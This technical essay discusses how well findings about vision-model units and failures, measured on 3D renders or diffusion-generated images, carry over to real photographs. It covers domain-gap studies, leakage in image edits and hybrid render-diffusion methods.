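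The highest activation a search finds should also be compared with the highest from the same number of random scenes, since the best of many random scenes is high too. If a unit's activations over random scenes follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10,000 will be close to 8, so a search that reaches 8 after 10,000 renders has done no better than random sampling. Comparing the result with the strongest photographs also helps, as it does when choosing a default scene.

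Finding an extreme does not show how often similar scenes occur. Suppose a network fails on a face only when five particular shape parameters all lie more than two standard deviations from the average. If the parameters vary independently and follow bell curves, about 4.6% of people exceed that limit on any one parameter, but only about one person in five million exceeds it on all five. To estimate how often a network fails, the experimenter needs random samples from a realistic distribution of faces.

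The width of the peak is easier to measure. Starting from a neuron's best stimulus, Tsai and Cox move a fixed distance away and search for the stimuli with the highest and lowest responses at that distance. They repeat this at greater distances and plot the highest and lowest responses as two curves. If the upper curve stays high, the neuron tolerates some large changes, and if the lower curve drops quickly, it is sensitive to others. For example, if the best stimulus for unit 217 is a dog on grass at noon, the upper curve might lead to dogs on tiles and the lower one to dogs seen from behind.

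When it is practical to test many images, a large library can replace the search and show the whole range of responses. Srinath and colleagues needed an evolutionary search because a recording session allows only a limited number of images. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning*, instead showed about 30,000 Blender renders of solid shapes to a network fitted to V4 recordings. The network predicts responses at 3,048 sites, each containing about 100 neurons.

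At 787 of these sites, or 26%, the preference for solid or flat shapes reversed when the surfaces had texture as well as shading. Sites with a weak preference were prone to reversing, so many of these changes may be small. But a search restricted to untextured shapes will return a best shape for a site even if the site responds weakly to all of them, and that shape can give the wrong impression of what the site prefers. One site seemed to prefer flat shapes strongly, but its responses to all the untextured shapes were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for its preferred natural images.

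## Whether findings from renders hold for photographs

Most of the tuning curves, accuracy profiles and failures described so far come from rendered images, but people mostly use vision models on photographs. Renders and photographs of the same scene can differ in ways that change a model's response, and this difference is called the domain gap. Despite the gap, the yaw experiment shows that turning the rendered dog caused unit 217's activation to change. But that change may depend on something found only in renders, in which case the tuning curve reflects the renderer as well as the unit.

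Suppose unit 217 responds to fine strands of fur. Path tracing tends to leave more visible grain in shaded areas, and a denoising filter removes some of the strands along with the grain. The activation therefore falls as the dog's flank turns away from the sun, so the yaw curve reflects the denoiser's effect on the fur. The mesh can cause similar problems. If an artist painted the fur onto a smooth body, no hairs stick out along the outline, and a unit that responds to such hairs does not activate at any yaw. Google Research (2022) warns that handmade 3D models often correspond poorly to real objects. Scenes can also be implausible, such as one in which a dog hovers just above the lawn. Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic scene may need more than one object in front of a background.

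### Three claims that could transfer

An experimenter who has measured a curve on renders might claim that photographs would produce the same activations, that they would put the levels in the same order, or that they would reveal the same weakness. One of these claims can be true when another is false. The table gives invented activations for three views of a dog.

| Images | Front | Three-quarter | Profile | What carries over to photographs |
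|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 6 | 4 | |
| Renders, case A | 5 | 3 | 1 | the order and the differences between levels |
| Renders, case B | 4 | 3 | 2 | the order only |
| Renders, case C | 3 | 4 | 2 | neither |

The domain gap acts here like another factor with two levels, render and photograph. In case A it has only a main effect, which lowers every activation by 3. In cases B and C it interacts with the view, but the interaction changes the order only in case C.

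A weakness found in renders can disappear in photographs even if the order of views by difficulty stays the same, because a weakness depends on a threshold. Suppose a classifier's margin for the correct class is 2 for the front view and −1 for the profile in renders, but 5 and 2 in photographs. The profile is harder in both, but the classifier gets it wrong only in renders, where the margin is below zero.

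Ruiz and colleagues set out what a simulator must satisfy for its failures to be informative. If L_s is a model's loss on a simulated image and L_r its loss on the corresponding real one, they require

P(|L_s − L_r| < ε) > θ,

where ε is small and θ is close to 1. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that a loss above 0.5 means an error. Whenever the two losses are within ε of each other, a simulated loss of 0.65 means a real loss above 0.55, which is also an error. A simulated loss of 0.52 could correspond to a real loss of 0.43, which is not. Clear failures are therefore better candidates for transfer than marginal ones. But the probability is an average over scenes. If θ is 95%, an adversarial search for the highest losses could find most of its failures among the other 5%, where the simulator is least realistic.

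Ruiz and colleagues also discuss a bound from domain adaptation theory. The error on real images is at most the error on simulated images, plus a distance between the two kinds of image, plus a term for differences in labelling. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of images. If some test can always tell renders from photographs, the distance is 2. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative, and only experiments can show how well a finding transfers.

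### A real room and its digital copy

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether the failures they found with 3DB also occur in photographs. They modelled a real studio room in 3D, copying its shapes and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a panoramic photograph. They used eight physical objects for which they also had 3D models. For each object, they chose ten renders with different positions and orientations, five that a ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified.

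They then rebuilt each scene in the room. A phone app laid a translucent copy of the render, or only its edges, over the camera view so they could line up the real object with the virtual one. They photographed the scenes with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro and ran the same classifier on the photographs.

The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases, or about 68 of 80 scenes. It got half of the renders right, so if its success on the photographs had been unrelated to its success on the renders, the expected agreement would have been 50%, however many photographs it got right. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 76% to 91%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because each object appears in ten of the scenes.

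The 85% is the average of two rates, which Leclerc and colleagues plot for each object, because there were equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified renders. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renders whose photographs the classifier also got right, and the negative predictive value is the share of misclassified renders whose photographs it also got wrong. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, neither can be below about 70%. At least about 70% of the failures in simulation therefore also occurred in the real room.

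Agreement tended to be higher for the bowl, mug and sandal than for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill. Scans capture metallic surfaces poorly, which may explain the difference. But there were only ten scenes per object, so a single scene changes an object's agreement by ten percentage points. Leclerc and colleagues say a more comprehensive study would be needed.

The room test is good evidence that failures due to pose can transfer when the digital copy is made carefully. It compares only whether each label is correct, so a render labelled "bucket" and a photograph labelled "cup" count as agreement. It also doesn't cover the experiments with animal skins or with liquids in the mug.

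Leclerc and colleagues did check some other results for the mug against ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set. In the renders, the classifier did worse when the side opposite the handle was visible and better when the bottom rim was visible. In the photographs, it also did worse on mugs whose handle was hidden and on mugs seen from higher camera angles, where the bottom rim is harder to see. The sample is small, since ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, but nobody arranged those photographs to match the renders.

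### Face networks with missing views

Ruiz and colleagues deliberately created weaknesses in face networks by removing photographs from the training data. They measured yaw on a scale from −1 to 1, where the ends are full profiles and 0.5 is a turn of 45 degrees. They trained one network on the full set of about 491,000 photographs, a second on the roughly 440,000 left after removing faces with yaw below −0.5, and a third on the roughly 449,000 left after removing faces with yaw above 0.5.

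The researchers then rendered 25 invented people from the front and at yaws from −1 to 1. They plotted the cosine similarity between the network's embeddings of each person's frontal render and that person's other renders. The table gives the area between the normal network's curve and each weakened network's curve.

| Faces missing from training | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
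|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw below −0.5 | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Yaw above 0.5 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Each weakened network differs most from the normal one on the side that was missing from its training. The middle interval is twice as wide as the others, so the average difference there is even smaller than the areas suggest. In full profile on the missing side, the weakened networks' similarities were 0.18 and 0.16 below the normal network's, while for frontal faces they differed by at most 0.01.

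The renders didn't locate the weakness perfectly. The network trained without strongly negative yaws also did worse on the positive side, where its similarity in full profile was 0.10 below normal. Someone who didn't know what was missing from the training photographs might therefore wrongly suspect a gap on both sides. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the weakened networks' generally lower scores to having less training data. But the other weakened network had only slightly more data, and its similarity on its intact side was just 0.01 below normal. There was only one network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could be responsible.

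This experiment shows that renders can reveal a gap in a collection of training photographs. It is weaker evidence of how the networks perform on photographs, because the researchers compared them only on simulated faces. Missing views probably hurt performance on real profiles too, but the effect could differ in size. Testing the weakened networks on real pairs of frontal and profile photographs would measure it.

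Ruiz and colleagues chose head pose partly because software can estimate it in real photographs and because it means the same thing in renders and photographs. Face shape and skin texture are much harder to check, because they have so many dimensions that it is almost impossible to find a real face close to a given simulated one. There is therefore no comparable test on photographs for the unusual faces that the team's adversarial search found, such as those with tucked-in jaws.

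Similar scores on renders and photographs are weak evidence of transfer by themselves. The face network that was right on 99% of random simulated pairs also scored 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard photo test. But the two scores measure different abilities, because each simulated pair showed the same person from the front and in profile, while the photo test also includes pairs of different people.

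### Layers that respond to real turning objects

Aubry and Russell repeated their variance decomposition for whole layers on ETH-80, which contains photographs of ten objects in each of eight categories, taken from 41 viewpoints. The table compares AlexNet's results on these photographs with its results on the renders.

| Layer | Viewpoint, renders | Rotation, photographs | Style, renders | Style, photographs |
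|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 26.4% | 35.4% | 28.2% | 21.6% |
| fc6 | 19.4% | 30.2% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| fc7 | 15.6% | 29.5% | 49.4% | 30.5% |

In photographs, as in renders, later layers depend relatively less on viewpoint and more on style, meaning which object is in the picture. The change is much smaller in photographs, where the share for rotation falls by about a sixth between pool5 and fc7, compared with about two fifths for viewpoint in renders. Style has a larger share than viewpoint in every layer for renders, but only in fc7 for photographs.

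These differences may be due more to the choice of objects and views than to the domain gap. The viewpoint share for renders also includes changes in position and size, and the renders cover at least 191 models per category. Ten objects offer less variety of style, which would probably lower the share for style even if all the images were renders. Rendering ten models per category from the same 41 viewpoints would show how much of the difference is due to the sample.

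Aubry and Russell also matched photographs of chairs to renders. They rendered each of their 1,261 chairs from 144 viewpoints, producing about 182,000 images. For each of 1,000 photographs, they then found the render with the most similar AlexNet features. The best match had the right orientation to within 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs with pool5 features, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. Random matches would be that close about 11% of the time (40 / 360) if the orientations were spread evenly around the circle.

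They then asked crowd workers to judge the style match for photographs whose orientation pool5 had recovered. The workers rated the match fair in 75% of cases and exact in 18%. So pool5 represents a photographed chair and a rendered chair in the same pose similarly enough for the match to work. However, the test only ranks renders by how close they are to the photograph. A photograph could be far from all of them, as in case A of the first table, and still be closest to the right one. The test therefore supports claims about order better than claims about absolute activation.

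### Objects that a model recognises poorly in renders

Before its other experiments, 3DB measured how often ResNet-18 recognised each 3D model in an easy pose on a white background. The table compares this accuracy for eight of the models with the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Object | Easy renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
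| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

Most objects are easier to recognise in the renders, as you would expect with a plain background. The bowl and the mug are exceptions. Someone who had only the renders would conclude that the network is bad at recognising bowls, but in photographs it recognises them more often than any other object in the table. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.24 across all eight objects and 0.65 without the bowl, so a single object can largely determine whether renders seem to predict how objects rank in photographs.

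Poor rendering may not explain the low scores. The mug and the bowl were among the objects with higher agreement between renders and photographs in the physical room. If poor rendering had caused most of their errors, the classifier should have recognised the real objects in many of the scenes where it had failed on the renders, and agreement would have been low. This particular mug and bowl may look unlike most of those in ImageNet. If so, even accurate renders of them could give misleading results about mugs and bowls in general.

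### Which flaws in a render matter most

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular real scene. *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, by Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues, used one to measure the effect of individual flaws in renders. They photographed household objects on a table and rendered the same objects with matching lamps, surroundings and ranges of camera positions. They then added one kind of flaw at a time to the renders, trained an object detector on each version, and tested it on photographs.

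The scores in the table are mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds the objects and how accurately it draws boxes around them, with 100 as a perfect score. Each score is an average over ten training runs. For flaws with several levels of severity, the table gives the score for the most severe level. The last two columns are for photographs of the same set of objects in varied surroundings and in crowded scenes.

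| Renders used for training | Matched photographs | Varied surroundings | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added flaws | 81.9 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Light at 10% of normal | 81.1 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
| Holes in the mesh | 80.0 | 55.2 | 27.4 |
| Wrong light recorded in the textures | 72.9 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Blurred textures | 71.0 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| Noisy, deformed mesh | 65.7 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

After training on clean renders that carefully copied the scene, the detector scored close to the 87.6 it reached after training on the matched photographs. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how accurately the detector placed its boxes. When a box only had to overlap the true one by half, the detector trained on clean renders scored 99.4. A deformed mesh did the most harm and dim light almost none. Holes in the mesh seemed harmless on the matched photographs but not in other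 surroundings.

The flaws affected some objects far more than others. The worst mesh noise lowered the pitcher's score from 90.4 to 4.7, mostly because the detector confused it with the coffee, but the mustard's score rose slightly, from 82.7 to 85.0. An experimenter who checks the domain gap for one object therefore can't assume that the result holds for others.

These detectors were trained on flawed renders and tested on photographs. A tuning experiment usually does the reverse, testing a network on renders after training it on photographs, so the same flaws may not matter to the same degree. Still, the results suggest repairing deformed meshes and blurred or wrongly lit textures before adjusting overall brightness. The artists who worked with the team estimated that repairing noise or holes takes about 6.8 hours per model, and repairing lighting or textures takes four to eight hours.

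More recent work alters finished renders to make them look more like photographs. Pasios (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap in Game Engine Synthetic Datasets*, combined a diffusion model with a network trained to give renders the look of a particular photo collection. The test images included 2,126 renders that copy real street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. Their distance from the corresponding photographs fell from 3.73 to 1.78 on a measure that compares distributions of CLIP embeddings. The test renders came from Virtual KITTI 2, made with the Unity engine, and from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, so these figures don't measure the gap for the newest engines. A smaller distance on this measure also doesn't guarantee that a particular unit responds more similarly to the altered renders and to photographs.

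### A check for a single unit

The tests described here compare correct answers, embeddings or whole layers, so the following check for a single unit is a proposal that borrows parts of them. It is in the spirit of *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, 2026), which argues that audits should predict a model's performance in the conditions where people will use it, and should use real data where possible.

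A real dog won't hold still on a turntable, so an experimenter could test unit 217 with a furry toy dog, provided that the toy excites the unit. They would scan the toy, photograph it on a lawn at several yaws, and render the scan at the same yaws in a copy of the garden. Overlaying the render on the camera view, as the 3DB team did, would help to align the two. The experimenter should also give both sets the same resolution and compression. Suppose the activations are as follows:

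| Yaw | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Renders | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The averages are 5.2 and 3.0, so the absolute activations don't transfer. To compare the order, the experimenter ranks the levels in each row and calculates Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a level's two ranks and *n* is the number of levels. Only 90 and 135 degrees swap places, so Σ *d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. With five levels, a random order would give 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. With three levels, even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in six, so the check needs at least five.

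A second series of photographs, taken on another day, shows how much agreement is possible. If the two series correlate at only 0.9 with each other, then renders that correlate with the photographs at 0.9 agree as well as could be expected. For a unit that seems invariant to yaw, the ranks are uninformative because they depend on tiny differences. The experimenter should instead check that the range of activations across yaws is also small in photographs, compared with the drop in activation when something hides the dog's head.

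Next, the experimenter repeats the series with a second renderer. In Blender, they can switch from Cycles to EEVEE and keep the same scene, though they may need to adjust some materials and lights. Because both renderers use the same scan, agreement between them can't rule out a flaw in the scan, so the experimenter also needs to test other assets. For units that respond to household items, Google Research offers 1,030 scanned objects under a licence that allows reuse with attribution.

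Photographs of real dogs in known poses would show whether the toy is a fair substitute. Matching renders to such photographs takes more work. *SAM 3D* (Chen, 2026) reports that an experienced artist can need hours to model an object from a picture. The paper's model estimates an object's shape and pose from an image, so it could turn a photograph that strongly excites unit 217 into a mesh for the experimenter to rotate, although the side of the dog facing away from the camera would be a guess.

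If the check fails, the pattern of results suggests where to look:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The curves from Cycles and EEVEE differ | the unit is sensitive to how the renderer computes light or smooths the image |
| The two renderers agree, but photographs of the toy differ | a flaw in the scan or in the copy of the garden |
| Renders and photographs of the toy agree, but real dogs differ | the toy is a poor substitute for a dog |

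## Rendered images compared with diffusion-generated images

An experimenter with no 3D assets can prompt an image generator for a dog on a lawn, and then for a dog on tiles. Many generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Their pictures usually look more like photographs than renders do. But a written prompt leaves most of the scene unspecified, and the generator fills it in.

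### How a diffusion model fills in a scene

Cuevas-Velasquez, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human Understanding with Controllable Synthesis*, describe how Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, first turns each training photograph into a smaller array of numbers called a latent. The diffusion model receives latents mixed with noise and learns to remove the noise, with the caption as a guide. The mixture is

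*z* = √α × *z*₀ + √(1 − α) × ε,

where *z*₀ is the photograph's latent, ε is random noise, and α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt at each step. The autoencoder then converts the finished latent into pixels.

The prompt "a dog on a lawn" specifies the animal and the ground, but the dog's yaw, its breed, the camera height and the position of the sun depend on the starting noise and on what the model learned from its training photographs. The noise comes from a random seed, and the same seed, prompt and settings normally reproduce the same picture. Changing "lawn" to "tiled floor" changes the rest of the scene even with the same seed, because the new words affect every step of generation, including the early ones that settle the layout. Tiled floors are mostly indoors,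 so the new dog may also be closer to the camera, lying down and lit by a lamp. If unit 217 responds differently, any of these changes could be the cause.

Words in a prompt can also interfere with each other. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) discusses the prompt "a yellow cat and a white dog", which can produce a yellow dog. Linking each word to the right region of the picture doesn't always prevent this, because the text embedding may already have mixed the colours and animals.

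An editor starts from an existing picture instead. One method adds moderate noise to the picture's latent and then removes it under a new prompt. With α = 0.9, the original latent has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32, so much of the scene survives. With α = 0.1, the weights are reversed, so the model can change more of the picture but has less of the original to guide it. Another method, inpainting, regenerates only a masked region and restores the rest from the original at each step. Many newer editors take a picture and a written instruction, such as "replace the lawn with tiles".

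### Control on one side, range on the other

A renderer sets factors as numbers, so two images can be made to differ by 5 degrees of yaw, and the same parameters give the same image every time, apart from any grain. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) adds that all views are consistent because they come from a single 3D scene. By contrast, generative models often ignore parts of a prompt, as *PUG* points out, and can reproduce images from their training data.

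Some image editors have sliders that set the strength of a change, but the steps have no physical unit. *SliderEdit++* (2026) found that earlier sliders often jump abruptly, and such a jump could be mistaken for a sharp step in a vision unit's tuning curve. *UniSlider* (2026) aims for steps that look equally large, but equal-looking changes in a dog's pose need not be equal in degrees.

Diffusion models depict a much wider range of things than rendered datasets do. PUG: ImageNet covers only 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while a diffusion model can be prompted for all 1,000 and for rare combinations, such as the fur cushion on a lawn that would help to show whether unit 217 responds to dogs or to fur.

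Diffusion-generated images also look more realistic than rendered ones. In *BLURD*, Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad (2024) asked people to rate images of human faces from 1 to 5 for photorealism. Path-traced renders averaged 2.42, images that Stable Diffusion made from text alone averaged 4.19, and real photographs averaged 4.70. The photographs showed celebrities in more varied poses and surroundings, which may have raised their score.

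A precisely controlled render can still be useless. Venkatesh and Velury (2026) prefer path tracing to diffusion in *BlendFusion* because diffusion models can distort geometry and invent objects. Their script placed cameras around every object in eight 3D scenes and rendered 51,264 images, but only 11,224 (22%) passed their filters, and in a cluttered barbershop scene only 5% did. Many of the rejected images were too dark, hid the object or showed nothing recognisable. An experimenter who sets up one dog in one garden would lose far fewer images.

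### Leakage and how to measure it

Leakage is a change in factors that the experimenter meant to hold fixed. If an instruction to replace the lawn also turns the dog, the background edit has leaked into the dog's yaw. To measure leakage, the experimenter must estimate each fixed factor from the finished picture. A pose estimator can supply the yaw, a depth estimator can supply the distance, and a segmentation mask can supply the dog's size and position.

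*SliderEdit++* measures how much one slider disturbs other attributes, and the same formula works for these estimates:

*D* = (1/*A*) Σ |*s*(*I*ₐ) − *s̄*|,

where *A* is the number of images in the series, *s*(*I*ₐ) is the estimate for image *a*, and *s̄* is the average estimate. Suppose an editor puts a dog on five surfaces and a pose estimator returns these yaws:

| Surface | Grass | Tiles | Sand | Snow | Carpet |
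|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated yaw | 30° | 34° | 28° | 52° | 31° |

The average is 35 degrees and *D* is (5 + 1 + 7 + 17 + 4) / 5, or 6.8 degrees. Part of *D* may be estimator error, since the estimator may be sensitive to the background. Running the estimator on renders of a dog at a fixed yaw on the same five surfaces would measure that error. If *D* is 2 degrees for those renders, most of the 6.8 degrees is probably leakage.

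A tuning curve measured on renders shows whether that much leakage matters. If unit 217's activation rises by 0.05 per degree of yaw, the 22-degree difference between the grass and snow pictures could account for 1.1 of any difference in activation. More generally, if the factors add up and their effects are roughly linear,

apparent effect = true effect + Σ (slope for factor *j*) × (average shift in factor *j*).

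Producing more images reduces only the error from leakage that varies at random. If the dog's yaw shifts by about 20 degrees in either direction, the activation varies by about 1, and an average over 100 images is accurate to about 0.1. But if the editor turns every dog on tiles 10 degrees further towards the camera, an error of 0.5 remains however many images the experimenter makes.

Masks can show whether an edit stayed in its intended region. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits photographs with FLUX.2 and Gemini, aligns each result with the original, and checks that the differences are concentrated inside a mask of the target. The alignment is designed to discount small shifts of the whole picture, but a unit may respond to them, so a tuning experiment should also compare the pictures before alignment.

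Editing a picture can change more than the intended part. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) warns that some editing methods pass the whole image through a diffusion model's autoencoder, so a forgery detector can seem accurate by reacting to this processing. A vision unit could react to it too, so the best baseline is the original photograph passed through the same autoencoder without an edit.

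The choice of judge also matters. In *SpatialEdit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rendered closely spaced views of a scene and tested how well different measures ranked them by distance from a reference view. A measure based on VGGT's reconstruction of the camera positions had a rank correlation of 0.932 with the true order, compared with 0.445 for GPT-4.1. This result is a good reason not to rely on a language model to judge small changes of view, although one may detect that a dog has changed breed.

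The model used to check the images may also share a weakness with the model under test. If DINOv2 embeddings hardly change when the dog's coat does, comparing them won't reveal an unintended change to the coat. That makes the comparison a poor check for an experiment on DINOv2.

### A generator with a known leak

Sarkar's third experiment tests whether an analysis of variance can reveal leakage. It compares two procedural generators, which draw 64 by 64 pixel images of coloured shapes by fixed rules. One generator controlled each factor independently. In the other, the style setting also changed the size of objects, with "rough" enlarging them by 30% and "sketchy" shrinking them by 21%. The table gives the F values for a model's loss on the images from each generator.

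| Factor | Independent generator | Entangled generator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 | +4.7 |
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 | −7.9 |
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

(The changes for colour and size differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.)

The values for style and size moved as expected. An object with a nominal size of 10 is 13 in the rough style and 7.9 in the sketchy one, so the size setting predicts the size in the picture less well and the style setting predicts it better. But the value for shape also fell by 4.1, although the leak didn't involve shape. The value for style rose by only slightly more, 4.7, so an analyst who didn't know about the leak could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

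The method also requires a leak-free generator for comparison, and it can detect only leaks that affect the model's loss. If the loss did not depend on an object's size, style could change that size by any amount without changing any F value. Measuring the area of each object's mask would detect this leak directly.

Neither generator was a diffusion model. Sarkar notes that diffusion models separate factors less well and that the audit still needs testing on them. Their leaks may also be harder to find, because they can affect many factors at once and differ from picture to picture.

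### BLURD: a render as a template

Hybrid methods use a 3D scene for control and a diffusion model for realism. In *BLURD*, Repasky and colleagues start with a human figure in Blender and produce each image in four steps:

1. Set the scene factors and path-trace the figure. The released images vary nine factors: age, gender, race, hairstyle, beard, hair colour, shirt colour, background and camera angle.
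2. Export a depth map, a normal map (the direction each surface faces) and a coarse map of the colours.
3. Write a prompt from the same settings.
4. Give the prompt, the three maps and the render to Stable Diffusion.

The maps are fed in through ControlNets, which are small networks added to the diffusion model. A ControlNet takes a control image, such as a depth map, as input and adds its output to the diffusion model's internal values, so the new picture tends to follow the map. As in ordinary editing, the diffusion model starts from the render with noise added.

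Repasky and colleagues also made a version from the prompt alone and another from the prompt with the depth and normal maps. With weak conditioning, the colours of the hair, shirt and background sometimes ran into one another. The full method scored 3.98 for photorealism, slightly below the 4.19 for the prompt alone but far above the 2.42 for renders. The researchers state that the full method gives as much control as rendering, but their survey measured only realism.

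The evidence on preserved factors is indirect. When a factor changed, the embeddings of different renders moved in very similar directions, but these directions were less similar in all the diffusion versions. Leakage could produce this drop in similarity. Suppose a new hair colour moves every embedding by the same vector, of length 3, and leakage adds another movement of length 3 in a different, unrelated direction for each person. The cosine between two people's changes is then about 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5, instead of 1. However, embeddings may vary more for realistic pictures even when nothing leaks, so we can't calculate the amount of leakage from the drop.

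A second test suggests that diffusion preserves outlines fairly well. Networks learned to label the parts of a face by training on either the renders or the diffusion pictures, with masks from Blender in both cases. Those trained on the diffusion pictures did better on real photographs. This would be unlikely if the masks no longer fitted the faces, although the added realism probably helped too.

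CLIP would be an unreliable way to evaluate these images. It matched full captions to images more accurately for the two weakly conditioned versions than for the full method, even though colours were visibly mixed in the weakly conditioned images. Repasky and colleagues suspect that the mixing comes from CLIP's own embeddings, which guide Stable Diffusion.

*BLURD* still needs good 3D models. Crude meshes produced visible flaws because the depth and normal maps copied the meshes' flat facets. Weakening the ControlNets or adding more noise hid the flaws but also reduced control over the factors.

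### More freedom, more drift

Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues measured this trade-off on a larger scale. They started with BEDLAM, a collection of Unreal Engine renders of people whose exact 3D pose is known, and used Stable Diffusion with four control images to make the people more realistic. They then trained networks to predict the pose from each picture, using the original labels. If the diffusion model moved an arm, the network was trained on a wrong label. The table gives the networks' average error in joint position on real images.

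| Training images | Error |
|---|---|
| Original renders | 96.6 mm |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.3 | 97.6 mm |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.5 | 98.4 mm |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.7 | 101.3 mm |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.9 | 104.4 mm |
| Diffusion, separate levels for body parts | 95.0 mm |

More noise gave the pictures more realistic detail but led to worse networks. At high noise levels, the model sometimes added a hand or put a face on the back of a head. The best version used a level of 0.35 for the head, hair and clothes, and 0.5 for the feet, because a lower level rarely turned bare feet into shoes. Combining control images also reduced the error. At a noise level of 0.5, the error was 104.9 mm with the depth map alone and 98.4 mm with depth, pose, edges and surface normals together.

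Leakage may not explain the whole increase. The pictures with more noise were also less similar to the real test images by a standard statistical measure, even though people would find them more realistic. Applying a pose estimator to each picture would distinguish between the two explanations.

Newer hybrids still have to balance control and realism. *Realiz3D* (2026) notes that a diffusion model fine-tuned only on renders can learn to follow the controls but lose photographic realism, so it trains on both renders and photographs. *AC3S* (2026) found that renders of CAD models can constrain a diffusion model too much when used directly as control images, so it adapts the conditioning and uses language models to write matching prompts. Its dataset has one million images spread evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a far wider range than PUG: ImageNet covers.

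### BlenderFusion: turning the object inside a photograph

*BlenderFusion* (Chen, Mehran and colleagues, 2025) starts from a photograph rather than a finished 3D scene. It cuts out each object, estimates its depth and converts it into a mesh. The user then moves, turns or recolours the mesh in Blender, which renders the scene before and after the edit. A modified Stable Diffusion then uses the photograph and both renders to repair flaws in the mesh and fill in anything the edit has uncovered. An experimenter could use this to turn the dog in one of the photographs that most excite unit 217, without building the rest of the scene in 3D.

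The final model learned from pairs of video frames, in which the camera often moves while the objects stay still. Early versions therefore moved the background along with the object. To counter this, Chen and colleagues used some training examples that hid objects in the source picture and others that moved an object while the camera stayed fixed. In the examples they show, the two kinds together largely stopped the background from moving with the object.

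The main measurements compare generated frames with real ones. On a collection of videos of everyday objects, the DINO embeddings of the generated and real objects had an average cosine similarity of 0.959, compared with 0.921 for the better of two earlier methods. The pixels differed more than this similarity suggests, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.06 decibels, which implies a typical error of 10^(−16.06/20), or about 16% of the full brightness range. A slight misalignment could cause much of this error, but it could also affect a unit that responds to fine texture.

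These tests changed the camera and objects together, so they don't measure leakage when only one of them changes. For that case, Chen and colleagues asked users to compare *BlenderFusion* with an earlier method, Neural Assets. Users preferred *BlenderFusion* in 88% of comparisons and Neural Assets in 7%. This shows a clear improvement, but the comparison didn't measure how far the background or the object's identity drifted. The examples also include changes of colour, texture and shape that the training videos didn't contain, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure what else changed.

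### What image editors hold fixed in 2026

General image editors are easier to use than these hybrids, but they control viewpoint poorly. Xiao and colleagues gave editors written instructions to move the camera by stated amounts and compared the results with renders of the correct view. Their viewpoint error is

VE = ½ (distance between the obtained and correct cameras / distance the camera should have moved + angle between them / 90°).

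An editor that returned the original picture would score 1 on the first term. If the correct view differed by 45 degrees, it would score 0.5 on the second, for an error of 0.75. This gives a useful baseline for the results:

| Editor | Viewpoint error (lower is better) | Score for moving an object (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana | 0.845 | 0.099 |
| Seedream 4 | 0.839 | 0.163 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.922 | 0.311 |
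| LongCat-Image-Edit | 0.802 | 0.373 |
| SpatialEdit | 0.243 | 0.673 |

The first four did about as badly as an editor that ignored the instruction, although the exact baseline depends on the mix of requests. Several of them now have newer versions. SpatialEdit, the authors' own model, did much better after training on 500,000 examples made largely with Blender. But if the two terms contribute equally to its error, its camera is still about 22 degrees off on average, which is too much for measuring most tuning curves. It also offers only eight views of an object. *GeoEdit* (2026), another specialised editor, was also far from exact in placing objects, scoring 57.9% on a measure of how well they overlap with their correct positions.

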